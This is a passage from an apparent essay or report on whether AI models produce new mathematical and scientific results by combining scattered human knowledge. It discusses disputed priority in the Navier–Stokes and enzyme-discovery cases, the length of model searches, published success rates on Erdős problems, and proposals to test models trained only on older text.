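Another paper settles the version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The usual plan was to extend that result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among them, but nobody found one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so some of its parts came from AI rather than from scattered human authors. Later discoveries may increasingly build on AI's earlier ones, as in Gwern's proposed loop.

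For most of these papers, nobody has yet separated the familiar parts from the new ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in all 372 solutions, but said the relevant mathematicians still had to understand them. A computer can check that a proof is correct without showing which earlier ideas it combines. Until specialists identify those ideas, the release is strong evidence that models can produce new mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how often they do it by combining what different people knew.

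### When people may have been there first

A language model has combined scattered knowledge into a new result only if nobody had already made the connection, which is hard to establish because some work is unpublished. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), human mathematicians, including Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were already nearing a solution.

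Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that the equations can break down with no outside force.

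If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach and the AI carried it out. If OpenAI is right, the model may have found the same approach independently, as people also do when a field is close to an answer. The proof does not help much in deciding between these accounts. It is 166 pages long, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

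Biology has a similar dispute. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the agents searched genetic data for patterns, which is a different task from connecting ideas published by separate authors.

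People raised related concerns about the October release. The mathematician Peter Woit asked in *Slopocalypse* (2026) whether OpenAI's model had drawn on mathematicians' private work. The question is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the model did so.

Models can also obscure where published ideas came from. Wood notes that the original unit-distance paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such a reference, readers usually assume the author did not know the earlier work. A language model was probably trained on it, so a missing citation is weak evidence of whether the model reinvented an idea or reproduced it from its training data. Alon and colleagues could list the ingredients only because several of them happened to know the number theory.

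### What the models had besides prediction

These models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so their successes don't show that predicting text is enough to combine what many people know. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit-distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added program to guide its search. That description rules out those two explanations for the proof, but it doesn't show how much the model relied on what it learned from human text and how much on what it learned by practicing on problems.

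The models also searched for a long time. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Tsimerman thinks part of AI's advantage is that a model can explore a complicated construction for a long time without being overwhelmed. Bloom credits the unit-distance result to patience combined with broad technical knowledge. These cases suggest that broad knowledge needed to be paired with a long search, which would partly answer Patel's question.

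How people phrase a problem can also matter. Price and Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems seem easier than they were. One might expect this from a system trained to predict text, since documents about unsolved problems seldom end with a solution. The model may already have had an ability that it didn't use when told a problem was unsolved.

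Some groups have partly answered Tao's complaint about unreported failures by publishing how many problems they tried. A Google DeepMind team tested Gemini on 700 Erdős problems in January 2026, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353. OpenAI's October release covered 372 out of about 4,000 problems, though 27% of the 372 were solved only in special cases. The lists differ too much for these rates to show a trend, but even in 2026, each search failed on most of the problems it tried.

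By this report's definition, a model that solves 9% of a list of open problems has transcended everyone who wrote its training data, because each of them scores zero on that list. They score zero because such lists leave out every problem that somebody has solved. The model might do worse than a specialist on a list that also included the problems the specialist had solved. The human scores also don't show what people could have done with comparable effort, which is Wood's point about the experts who never met.

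### Training only on old text

A cleaner test would use a model whose training text ends before a known discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have read the answer, and physicists could compare its proposal with a theory they understand well.

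Testing Zahavy's claim would require training text that ends before 1907, when Einstein published a first version of the equivalence principle. A model with a 1911 cutoff could already have been trained on that step, which Zahavy considers impossible for language models. The mathematics of curved spaces that general relativity needed was in print by 1901. The model's task would still be extraordinarily hard, but it would be closer to joining existing ideas, because it would have to connect the equivalence principle with special relativity and that geometry.

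Such a model would have much less text to learn from than current ones, so it could fail simply because it was too weak. If it succeeded, the answer might have leaked into its training data. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and one misdated page could reveal the answer. Even experts miss such leaks. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI on problems whose proofs they had not yet published. One of them, Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, and the Internet Archive had kept a copy. The people who run the test also know what the model is supposed to discover, and their prompts can steer it toward that result.

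*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this kind of test. Researchers gave the unit-distance problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, using a program that coordinates many copies of the model. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft built on the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. The program carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next, which gave the model some of the memory that Gwern thought was missing. If Gemini's training text ends before OpenAI's announcement, two companies' models combined the same ideas independently, and OpenAI's success was not just a lucky run. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. If their prompt revealed this, the model started with the first of Gowers's hints, which most mathematicians had lacked for 80 years.

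Swanson's discovery would be a more modest test than general relativity. To pass, a model trained only on medical articles from before 1986 would have to propose fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome without also proposing dozens of equally plausible treatments that later failed.
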